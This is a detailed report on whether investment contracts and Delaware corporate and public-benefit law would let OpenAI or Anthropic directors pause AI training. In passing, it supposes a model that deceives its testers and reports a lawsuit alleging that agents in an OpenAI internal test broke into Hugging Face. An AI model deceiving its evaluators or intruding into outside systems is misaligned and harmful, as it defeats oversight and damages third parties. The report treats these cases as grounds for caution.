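### Amazon's $35 billion commitment

Amazon's investment in OpenAI, also from February 2026, looked much more like a payment for technical progress. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion by the end of March and another $35 billion later. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) allowed the company to buy the remaining shares at any time, and required it to buy them all after either a US stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". In the second case, Amazon would have to pay within five business days of OpenAI's notice.

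Amazon removed the definition of that event from the published copy. According to Calcbench, the Financial Times reported that the event was artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but nobody outside the deal knows whether Amazon's contract used that definition. Altman said on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* cites this as a sign that the milestone was something else. His remark doesn't seem to address that, though, because a deal that pays out at AGI is different from one that stops there.

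The published text did not require OpenAI to reach the milestone, whatever it was. OpenAI had to use "commercially reasonable efforts" only to keep its other promises to Amazon and to certify that it had kept them. A training pause would therefore have delayed the $35 billion without breaching the published terms. If the delay had lasted beyond 31 December 2028 and OpenAI had not listed its shares, Amazon's obligation would have expired.

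Withdrawing models could have had more serious consequences. On the same day, the companies signed a collaboration agreement to offer services using OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If either side had validly ended that agreement, the $35 billion commitment would have ended too. The collaboration agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether taking a model off the market would have given Amazon grounds to end it. Amazon also removed from its public filings the descriptions of several "specified events" that would have let it withhold payment, and a halt in development could, in principle, have been one of them.

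These conditions are no longer holding up any money. Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, as PYMNTS reported in *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and 张, citing the Financial Times, wrote in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* that it had not reached the technical milestone either. Amazon instead used its right to buy early.

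According to the same report, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had considered legal action because the Amazon deal might breach its rights. So for a few months, Microsoft's contract seems to have delayed OpenAI's money more than the AGI milestone did.

### Nvidia, AMD and the pace of chip deployment

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each of ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems in data centers. Nvidia then warned its stockholders that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy a $30 billion stake instead, with no deployment milestones.

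Under the original plan, each gigawatt would have brought OpenAI roughly $10 billion if Nvidia had spread the money evenly. A pause long enough to slow construction would have delayed those payments. A short one probably would not have, because OpenAI could have kept installing chips while it stopped training. The stake that Nvidia actually bought does not depend on chip installation or training.

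In AMD's deal, by contrast, the chipmaker gives its customer the right to buy shares. AMD announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would receive warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first part vests when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest vests as its purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones that AMD did not describe in its announcement. At $600 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

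Under the announced terms, AMD's warrants depend on OpenAI buying and deploying chips, which it could use to serve customers. OpenAI would therefore lose warrants in a training pause only if it also cut or postponed its orders. The warrants expire in October 2030, so it could lose some of them for good if it fell far enough behind. They are the only disclosed equity term among these deals under which a long pause could still directly cause OpenAI a loss.

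### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave AGI a legal meaning. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which left AGI itself outside the deal. The companies later needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, an automated AI researcher would not have counted as AGI unless it could also generate profits on that scale.

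The companies rewrote the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced what would change after verification:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, although it would spread the payments already due over a longer period.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud.
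- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

OpenAI had more to gain from reaching AGI early. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that share applied to all of the roughly $36 billion OpenAI expected to earn in 2026, each year's delay in reaching AGI would have cost it about $7 billion. Microsoft stood to lose that income, but once OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft would also have been free of limits on the computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

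A pause would not have breached the October terms as announced. But it would have delayed the date when OpenAI could stop paying, so the company had a financial reason not to pause.

That reason largely disappeared in April 2026. Under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI pays the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the amendment removed the AGI condition.

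They are probably right about the payments, but the research rights are less clear. In April, Microsoft did not mention these rights or say whether the expert panel still exists. The rights could matter for automated research because the October terms defined research to include models meant only for internal use. If those terms still apply, Microsoft may have rights to an automated researcher that OpenAI has decided not to release, and OpenAI could end those rights before 2030 by getting AGI verified. Outsiders can't tell whether they apply because both companies have published only summaries.

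As things stand, a pause would not change the percentage of revenue OpenAI owes Microsoft. If the pause reduced OpenAI's revenue, the payments would also fall, and OpenAI might not reach the cap before 2030. But a pause by OpenAI alone would not necessarily stop work based on its technology. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI by itself or with other companies, and it could start from OpenAI's models, which it has a license to use.

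### Whether any agreement requires an automated researcher

No investment agreement with published terms obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to build an automated AI researcher. Where investors tied money to technical progress or chip deployment, they set conditions for releasing it. A company that misses those conditions because it pauses forgoes the money but doesn't breach the agreement by missing them.

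| Investment in OpenAI | What the money or right depended on | Effect of a training pause today | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 funding round | Restructuring within two years | None; OpenAI has restructured | Press reports only |
| SoftBank, 2025 | Restructuring by the end of 2025 or early 2026 | None; SoftBank has paid | SoftBank's summary |
| SoftBank, 2026 | Set dates and customary closing conditions | None under the disclosed terms | SoftBank's summary |
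| Amazon, 2026 | A listing or an undisclosed milestone | None; Amazon has paid | The letter, with key definitions removed |
| Nvidia, 2026 | No deployment milestones | None under the disclosed terms | Company statements and press reports |
| AMD warrants | Chip deployment, AMD's share price and other milestones | Delay or loss if OpenAI slows its orders | AMD's summary |
| Microsoft, as amended in 2026 | Revenue share runs through 2030 whatever the technology does | No change in the percentage | Both companies' summaries |

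The missing text of Amazon's collaboration agreement or the full Microsoft contract could include a duty to develop new models. Even so, a promise to supply a cloud company with new models would be very different from a promise to automate research, and an AI company could probably meet that duty by releasing modest improvements.

Anthropic's investors have also held money back. Amazon had paid $18 billion of a possible $33 billion by the summer of 2026, according to 张. Google's right to defer financing depends on Anthropic's revenue, so a release pause or a withdrawal would be more likely to trigger it than a training pause.

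### Leverage without a veto

An investor may not need any of these clauses. The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that paying in stages gives investors informal control, even over a company formally controlled by people chosen to protect the public.

His argument starts from the fact that young companies spend money faster than they earn it. Venture capitalists give them enough for a year or two and then decide whether to give more. As the cash runs down, the investors' bargaining power grows. The company can look for money elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the ones who know it best have refused. An investor could therefore demand the early release of an unsafe product as a condition of the next round. Even directors who cared only about the public might agree if they believed the company would otherwise fail and that its failure would be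 worse for society.

Weiss adds that large technology companies have a second source of leverage, because they supply computing power and data as well as money. Founders and star executives also have leverage, since they can threaten to leave.

Weiss gives the demand for an early release as a hypothetical example and does not document a real case. He also says that staged financing is most powerful in a company's early stages, when cash is short. That describes Anthropic poorly, because a six-month training pause would use only about 5% of the money it had after its share sales. An investor's threat to withhold the next few billion would therefore not frighten its board. Amazon and Google could not easily threaten to withhold chips either, because their long-term contracts oblige them to deliver what Anthropic has paid for.

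Weiss's argument fits OpenAI much better, despite the size of its funding rounds. OpenAI closed its main 2026 round with $122 billion of committed capital, according to Tech Times. Even with the smaller November round, that covers less than half of the $278 billion funding gap OpenAI projected through 2030. If that projection holds, the company will have to go back to investors, probably several times.

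There is some evidence that one investor's doubts would not stop OpenAI from raising money. Nvidia cut its planned investment by 70% after months of public uncertainty, and OpenAI still completed the round at a valuation of $852 billion. Large investors also have a lot to lose if they withhold money. SoftBank, for example, would damage a stake that cost it $64.6 billion. But Nvidia pulled back during a boom, while OpenAI was promising rapid growth. If OpenAI had just announced an open-ended pause, many investors might have the same doubts at once, and each would be harder to replace.

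The timing of a pause may therefore matter more than the wording of existing agreements. A board whose company had just raised enough money for two years could stop training and wait. A board negotiating the next round when its automated researcher was nearly ready would be in a much weaker position. Before signing, investors could ask for assurances that development would continue.

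## Whether directors may lawfully choose a pause

An investor who opposes a pause can refuse to put in more money. A shareholder can also sue, arguing that the directors breached their duties by pausing. The outcome would depend mostly on Delaware law, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated there.

Delaware law gives the power to run a company to its board. Stockholders elect the directors but don't vote on whether to train a model. The chief executive normally has to carry out the board's decisions, even if he or she disagrees with them. A lawsuit over a pause would therefore mostly be about how and why the directors made their decision.

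### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, which are legal duties to act for their benefit. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had breached this duty when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or getting a proper valuation. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. For example, a director with a large stake in a rival AI company would risk breaching this duty by voting for a pause that would send customers to that rival.

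Courts enforce these duties less strictly than one might expect. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors are supposed to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues them. For most business decisions, that test is the business judgment rule. The judge presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. Unless the plaintiff shows otherwise, the judge will let any rational decision stand. If most of the directors had a conflict of interest, they lose this protection and usually have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company.

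A board could qualify for this protection when it decides to pause by doing some fairly ordinary preparation. It would hear from the company's safety researchers, ask the finance staff what a pause would cost, consider narrower steps such as holding back one model, and record its reasons. A court would then almost certainly not interfere, even if the pause turned out to be an expensive mistake. The directors would be more exposed to legal challenge if the chief executive announced a pause in an interview and the board approved it afterwards without papers or discussion.

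Directors seldom pay damages, even when they have been careless. Delaware lets a company add a clause to its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies have one. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a stockholder who wanted money from the directors would have to prove one or the other. The money would normally go to the company, because stockholders usually bring these suits on its behalf.

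### Putting another purpose ahead of profit

The best-known case against directors with a social purpose is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford, who owned 58% of Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends while it held a very large surplus. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and he testified that he hoped to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and it ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million.

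The same court refused to stop the new plant. The judges said they were not business experts and that the expansion might well pay off in the long run. Ford therefore lost only on the cash he was withholding from shareholders. A training pause is much closer to a decision about how to run the business, which the court left to him.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the closest Delaware has come to a ruling against a public-spirited board. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist and ran it largely as a free service. eBay owned 28% and had started a competing site. To keep eBay from gaining control, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for a stockholder to buy more shares. They said it would protect craigslist's culture of community service, even after their deaths. The court struck it down because directors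 of a for-profit company could not use such a defense to protect a purpose unrelated to the value of the stock. But it did not order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements.

Directors who turned down money for a reason connected to the business have done better in court. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder of the Chicago Cubs sued, claiming that the baseball team was losing money because it refused to install lights for night games, which every other major-league team played. He alleged that the majority owner thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood around the stadium. An Illinois court dismissed the suit, reasoning that a decline in the neighborhood might hurt the team in the long run and that directors had no legal duty to follow the rest of the industry.

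The Delaware Supreme Court also lets directors choose the time frame for pursuing the company's goals. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), it held that directors did not have to abandon a considered long-term plan for a short-term gain to stockholders.

Whether a pause at an ordinary corporation is lawful could therefore depend on how the directors explain it. Suppose a board stops training because its newest model deceives the people testing it, and the directors believe that releasing or building on such a model could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke the government into shutting the company down. Those reasons concern the company's own future, so the business judgment rule should protect the decision. If the same board instead recorded that a pause would make the company permanently less valuable and that it was going ahead only for humanity's sake, a stockholder could use that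 record much as eBay used Newmark and Buckmaster's testimony. Company lawyers know this, so boards would rarely create such a record, and a judge could seldom tell whether the business reasons a board gave were its real ones.

### Companies with a controlling founder

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of Meta's equity when Laster ruled, but his shares carried ten votes each and gave him control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through the same kind of shares. If the founders of either company wanted a pause, public stockholders who disagreed could not outvote them and could only sell their shares or sue. The founders could also replace any director who objected.

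The suit would be hard to win because control alone is not a conflict of interest, and Zuckerberg's stake was worth about $67.6 billion, so a pause that damaged Meta would have cost him more than anyone. But according to Laster, a controlling stockholder who uses his votes must not harm the company or its other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Newmark and Buckmaster controlled craigslist, and a court still struck down their poison pill.

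The Meta case also limits the reasons such a board can give. James McRitchie, a stockholder, argued that most of Meta's investors owned shares across the whole economy. Institutions held 75% of its publicly traded stock, and the law required many of them to diversify. He said that if Meta made money in ways that hurt everyone else, those investors would lose more on their other shares than they gained on Meta. He concluded that the directors should manage the company for the good of the whole economy.

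That is close to the economic argument for an AI pause, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people and companies other than its developer (a negative externality). Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, and that neither society nor investors' other holdings count separately. Orrick, which defended Meta, describes the duty in *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) as one to maximize the corporation's long-term value.

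Directors of an ordinary company may still help outsiders if stockholders also benefit in some rational way. Laster cited an earlier decision that allowed a charitable gift for this reason. Meta's board could therefore defend a pause by citing the benefit to Meta, but its defense would be weak if it cited only the benefit to the world. Laster added that a company that wanted its directors to serve wider interests could change their duties through its certificate of incorporation.

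### What the public benefit statute changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such a change by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. In Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, section 362 defines the form and section 365 makes this weighing a duty of the directors.

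Anthropic's stated public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A temporary pause to fix a dangerous model easily fits that purpose, but permanently ending AI development fits less well because the purpose includes developing AI. Directors who wanted to stop permanently would have to argue that there was no responsible way to continue, which is roughly the condition Amodei attached to his promise to stop.

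PBC status mainly changes the reasons a board may legally give for a pause. Anthropic's directors could write down that a pause will probably cost stockholders money, that they have considered how much, and that the danger to the public justifies the loss. That record would invite a lawsuit at an ordinary corporation, but at a PBC it would be good evidence that the directors had done what section 365 requires.

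The same section makes the duty easy to satisfy. A director's decision about the balance satisfies it if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who gets the balance wrong but has no conflict also hasn't acted in bad faith or disloyally under the rules on damages and indemnification. If the company has the usual clause freeing directors from damages for carelessness, a stockholder can collect almost nothing from such a director.

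A PBC's board would get the same protection if it decided to carry on. The directors could conclude, after proper discussion, that a new model's benefits outweighed its risks, and a stockholder who challenged that decision would face the same lenient test. The statute therefore permits a pause but does not require one. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, likewise concluded that any fiduciary duties owed by the people who guard the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic do not prevent them from putting other goals ahead of profit. OpenAI has also had a special rule for its board's safety decisions since its 2025 restructuring.

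People outside the company cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI system could sue the company for the injury, but not the directors for failing to weigh public safety properly.

Even stockholders need a minimum holding to sue over the balance. Section 367 sets it at 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company's stock trades on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. The dollar figure therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million. At Anthropic's $83 offer price, $2 million worth of stock is about 24,100 shares. Stockholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum. Because the calculation uses the market price on the day they sue, a pause that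 halved the share price would double the number of shares they needed.

That is a low barrier for an investment fund, although it would keep out most individuals acting alone. The minimum applies in addition to the usual rules for suits on a company's behalf, which generally require the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the decision. A fund therefore might not be able to buy $2 million of stock after a pause and then sue over it.

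For OpenAI the barrier is far higher while the company remains unlisted. At the $852 billion valuation of its main 2026 funding round, a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. SoftBank, Amazon and Microsoft each hold more than that, but an ordinary employee or small fund would need to join with many other shareholders. If OpenAI lists its shares, the minimum will fall to $2 million.

Nobody can be very confident about how judges would treat a pause by a PBC the size of Anthropic. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that few listed companies are PBCs and that all the others are much smaller. Two of them, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, have not had to consider shutting down their main line of research for the public's sake. Buyers of Anthropic's stock could at least see the risk, because the company described the balancing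 duty on the cover of its prospectus. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of that duty.

The statute gives a PBC two optional ways to make its pause pledge firmer. Its certificate could provide that failing to strike the balance the statute requires counts as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages and make them harder to recruit. The board must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit, and it could include the conditions for a pause in the standards it chooses for that report.

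### Whether a contract can take the decision away

Even if a board has the legal power to pause, an earlier contract may give somebody else a say. Companies routinely sign contracts that limit their choices, including cloud contracts and loans. A contract that gives one stockholder a veto over the board's decisions is more controversial, because Delaware law assigns those decisions to directors.

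The leading dispute concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. Under an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, the board needed his consent before taking various actions (Akin Gump, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, 2026). In February 2024, Laster held that much of the agreement was void because it took away powers that belonged to the board.

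Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. A company can now promise a current or future stockholder, in return for something of value, that it will take certain actions, will not take them, or will take them only with that stockholder's approval. But the contract cannot include a term that would be illegal in the company's certificate of incorporation, and directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign it and when they decide how to act under it.

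In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the court reasoned that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate, so the agreement was at worst "voidable", meaning that a stockholder could challenge it but only within a reasonable time. The pension fund that sued had waited nine years. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid and made no substantive ruling on the new section.

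A large investor could therefore try to buy a promise that an AI company will not stop training without the investor's consent. Section 122(18) seems to allow this, though the courts have not yet decided how such a promise fits with the directors' duties. If the board paused without consent, the company would be in breach. The investor would probably get damages rather than an order to resume training, since a judge would be as reluctant to supervise a research program in this case as under a compute contract. Other stockholders would have to challenge the veto soon after learning of it. The *Moelis* court measured the delay against a limit of about three years, so by 2030 it might be too late to challenge a veto disclosed in 2026.

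A company could use the same section to protect a pause by promising a stockholder with a safety mission that it would not resume training without that stockholder's approval. A public pledge is much weaker, because it is not a contract with anyone in particular and a later board can drop it. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a provision that would have stopped newly elected directors from removing a takeover defense for six months. The court held that a restriction on a future board's basic powers had to be in the certificate of incorporation. A resolution forbidding the next board to resume training would have the same problem.

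### A takeover bid during a pause

A pause might lower a company's share price, which would make the company cheaper to buy. A buyer could then restart the training the board had stopped.

The directors of an ordinary corporation can usually resist a bid that they honestly think is too low, but once they decide to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price. Delaware's Supreme Court set out that rule in *Revlon* (1986). Revlon's directors had favored one buyer partly because it agreed to support the value of notes that the company had issued. The court held that they had breached their duty of loyalty, because protecting the noteholders no longer benefited the stockholders. By the same reasoning, the board of a paused AI company could not accept $80 a share from a buyer who promised to continue the pause if another buyer offered $90 and planned to end it.

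A PBC's directors have more freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference for Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's board could have considered who the buyer was, but it would still have had to give the price some weight. Delaware's courts have not settled how large a premium such a board may refuse.

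The issue may not arise at Anthropic for some time, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and a buyer would have trouble acquiring the company without their support. Alphabet and Meta have similar protection. The *Revlon* rule doesn't force a controlling founder to sell his shares.

### If the company runs out of money

A long pause could also leave a company unable to pay its debts. Insolvency changes directors' duties less than people often assume. In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent company may sue its directors on the company's behalf, but not for breaching a fiduciary duty owed to the creditors themselves. The court also held that creditors have no such right when a company is merely close to insolvency.

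A company is insolvent if it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or if its debts exceed its assets and it has no reasonable prospect of recovering. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments far exceed its cash, but they do not make it insolvent, because most of that money is for capacity it has not yet received. OpenAI would be at greater risk of insolvency in a long pause, because it depends on raising new money to cover its losses.

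Creditors who sued over a pause would still face the business judgment rule. The Court of Chancery held in *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015) that directors of an insolvent company may keep pursuing a risky strategy if they believe in good faith that it will increase the company's value. Creditors of a PBC would also have to base their claim on ordinary carelessness or disloyalty, because Section 367 lets only people who own enough shares sue over how directors balance competing interests, and creditors as such own none.

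Creditors might not oppose a training pause. A lender gets the same interest whether or not the company builds an automated researcher, so it may prefer steady income from existing models to an expensive, risky attempt at the next one. Lenders would worry much more if the company withdrew its existing models.

Bankruptcy is a greater danger to the pause itself. A court could approve the sale of the company's assets, including the weights of the model the directors had thought too dangerous to develop further. The highest bidder might be the one least worried about the danger. A board would therefore do better to pause while the company still has plenty of cash, even though pausing may seem less urgent then.

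### Stockholders' own reasons to want a pause

So far the pause has appeared as something that stockholders would oppose. They may have good financial reasons to want one.

The first is liability. In September 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, pointed to product liability as a reason for a company to hold back a dangerous system. Product liability law can make a company pay damages for harm caused by a defective product, in some cases even if the company took reasonable care. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app.

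A company can face liability before it sells anything. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The agents that broke in were part of an internal test, so a pause in training or testing might have prevented the attack, while holding back a release would not have. The allegations are unproven, and the cost to OpenAI could be small next to its spending on chips. Still, a board that paused after a similar warning could now cite the lawsuit to explain how the pause protected stockholders.

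Directors also have a duty to oversee the company's main risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes settled for $237.5 million. These claims are for breach of the duty of loyalty, so the usual clause protecting directors from damages does not cover them.

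An AI company's board could face this kind of suit if it received repeated reports of dangerous behavior and did nothing. But the plaintiff must show bad faith, and courts have been more willing to find it when directors ignored legal requirements than when they took a business risk that went wrong. A board that discussed the reports seriously and decided to continue would probably not be held liable. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to investigate a danger, but less reason to pause because of it.

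A pause could benefit stockholders financially, even if it reduced the company's value in the short term. Suppose, as a rough example, that a pause would reduce OpenAI's value by $25 billion, about 3% of its $852 billion valuation. Stockholders would still come out ahead on average if the pause also lowered, by more than three percentage points, the chance of a disaster that destroyed the company. People who think advanced AI is as dangerous as several of its developers say could easily believe that a well-timed pause would reduce the risk by that much.

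The calculation leaves out most of the harm, however. Stockholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If the disaster did $5 trillion of damage, they would bear at most $852 billion, about a sixth of it, and other people would bear the rest. So a pause could save the world far more than it costs and still cost the company's owners more than it saves them. In that case, a PBC's directors can lawfully choose the pause and say why. The directors of an ordinary corporation would need a reason related to the company's value.

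### The case that a lone pause helps only rivals

A stockholder who opposed a pause would probably argue that it sacrificed the company without making anyone safer. If one developer stops, its rivals can hire its researchers, win its customers and build the same dangerous system a few months later. Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to rush to take the profitable opportunities that a more cautious company gives up. On this view, a pause serves neither of the interests that a PBC's directors must balance, because stockholders lose money and the public gains little.

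They support their more general warning with the history of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the fight that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

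The Ben & Jerry's case is an imperfect comparison for AI companies. Its directors lost because Unilever controlled the business and could work around them, whereas a board that controls its own company can enforce a pause there, though not at other companies. OpenAI has a similar problem to Ben & Jerry's, since Microsoft has a license to its models and is free to pursue advanced AI without it.

Anthropic's October filing gives opponents of a lone pause some support. Mowshowitz concluded from it that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would take the steps it supports for slowing AI only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other companies, so Mowshowitz's reading may have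 been too strong, at least for short delays. If Anthropic paused for much longer, a stockholder suing over the decision would cite the filing against the directors. Whether the filing had misled investors would be a separate question under securities law.

Competitive pressure could weaken a board's resolve to pause even if no one sued. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that competition from less restrictive models, including open-source ones from China, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. Directors could lawfully give in to that pressure or resist it.

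The strength of the argument about rivals depends heavily on the length of the pause. A company that stops for six weeks to repair a model loses six weeks, some of which it may recover if the repaired model works better, but a company that stops for two years while others continue might never catch up. A board planning the longer pause would want evidence that it could influence its rivals, perhaps by revealing a danger they had missed or persuading a government to act.

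A judge would not try to decide which side had the better forecast. Sensible, informed directors could hold either position, and the business judgment rule exists to keep courts out of such disagreements. A stockholder who wanted training to resume would usually have a better chance by replacing the directors than by suing them.

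## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and who can halt its work

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that trains the models and sells ChatGPT, so investors do not elect the board. One of the Foundation's committees can block the company's decisions about safety. These powers took their present form in a restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, after a year of review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

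### From capped profits to ordinary stock

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Fried and Reiter quote OpenAI's warning to each investor to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors had full control of the subsidiary and apparently no duty to earn its investors anything, so they could have voted to stop all research.

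In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and make the nonprofit a minority stockholder that ran charitable projects. The attorneys general could object because they supervise charities. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the change, compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome:

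| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | Only on safety and security |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |
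| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No special right |

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Later funding rounds have changed these percentages. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September.

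Investors mainly gained the removal of the caps, which they had pressed for. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* lists uncapped shares among the terms of the 2024 funding round. Everyone now holds the same kind of ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company. This gives investors more reason to oppose a pause, because without a cap they can lose any amount of future profit. Under the old terms, an investor who expected to reach the cap anyway would have lost little except time.

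The company argued that the change also benefited the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. The two documents contain largely the same commitments. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing.

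The Foundation can appoint and remove directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. This power doesn't depend on how much ordinary stock the Foundation owns, so selling new stock to investors doesn't weaken it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells itself, changes its mission or, with some exceptions, creates other shares that vote on directors. An investor who wanted to end a pause by buying control would have to persuade the Foundation first.

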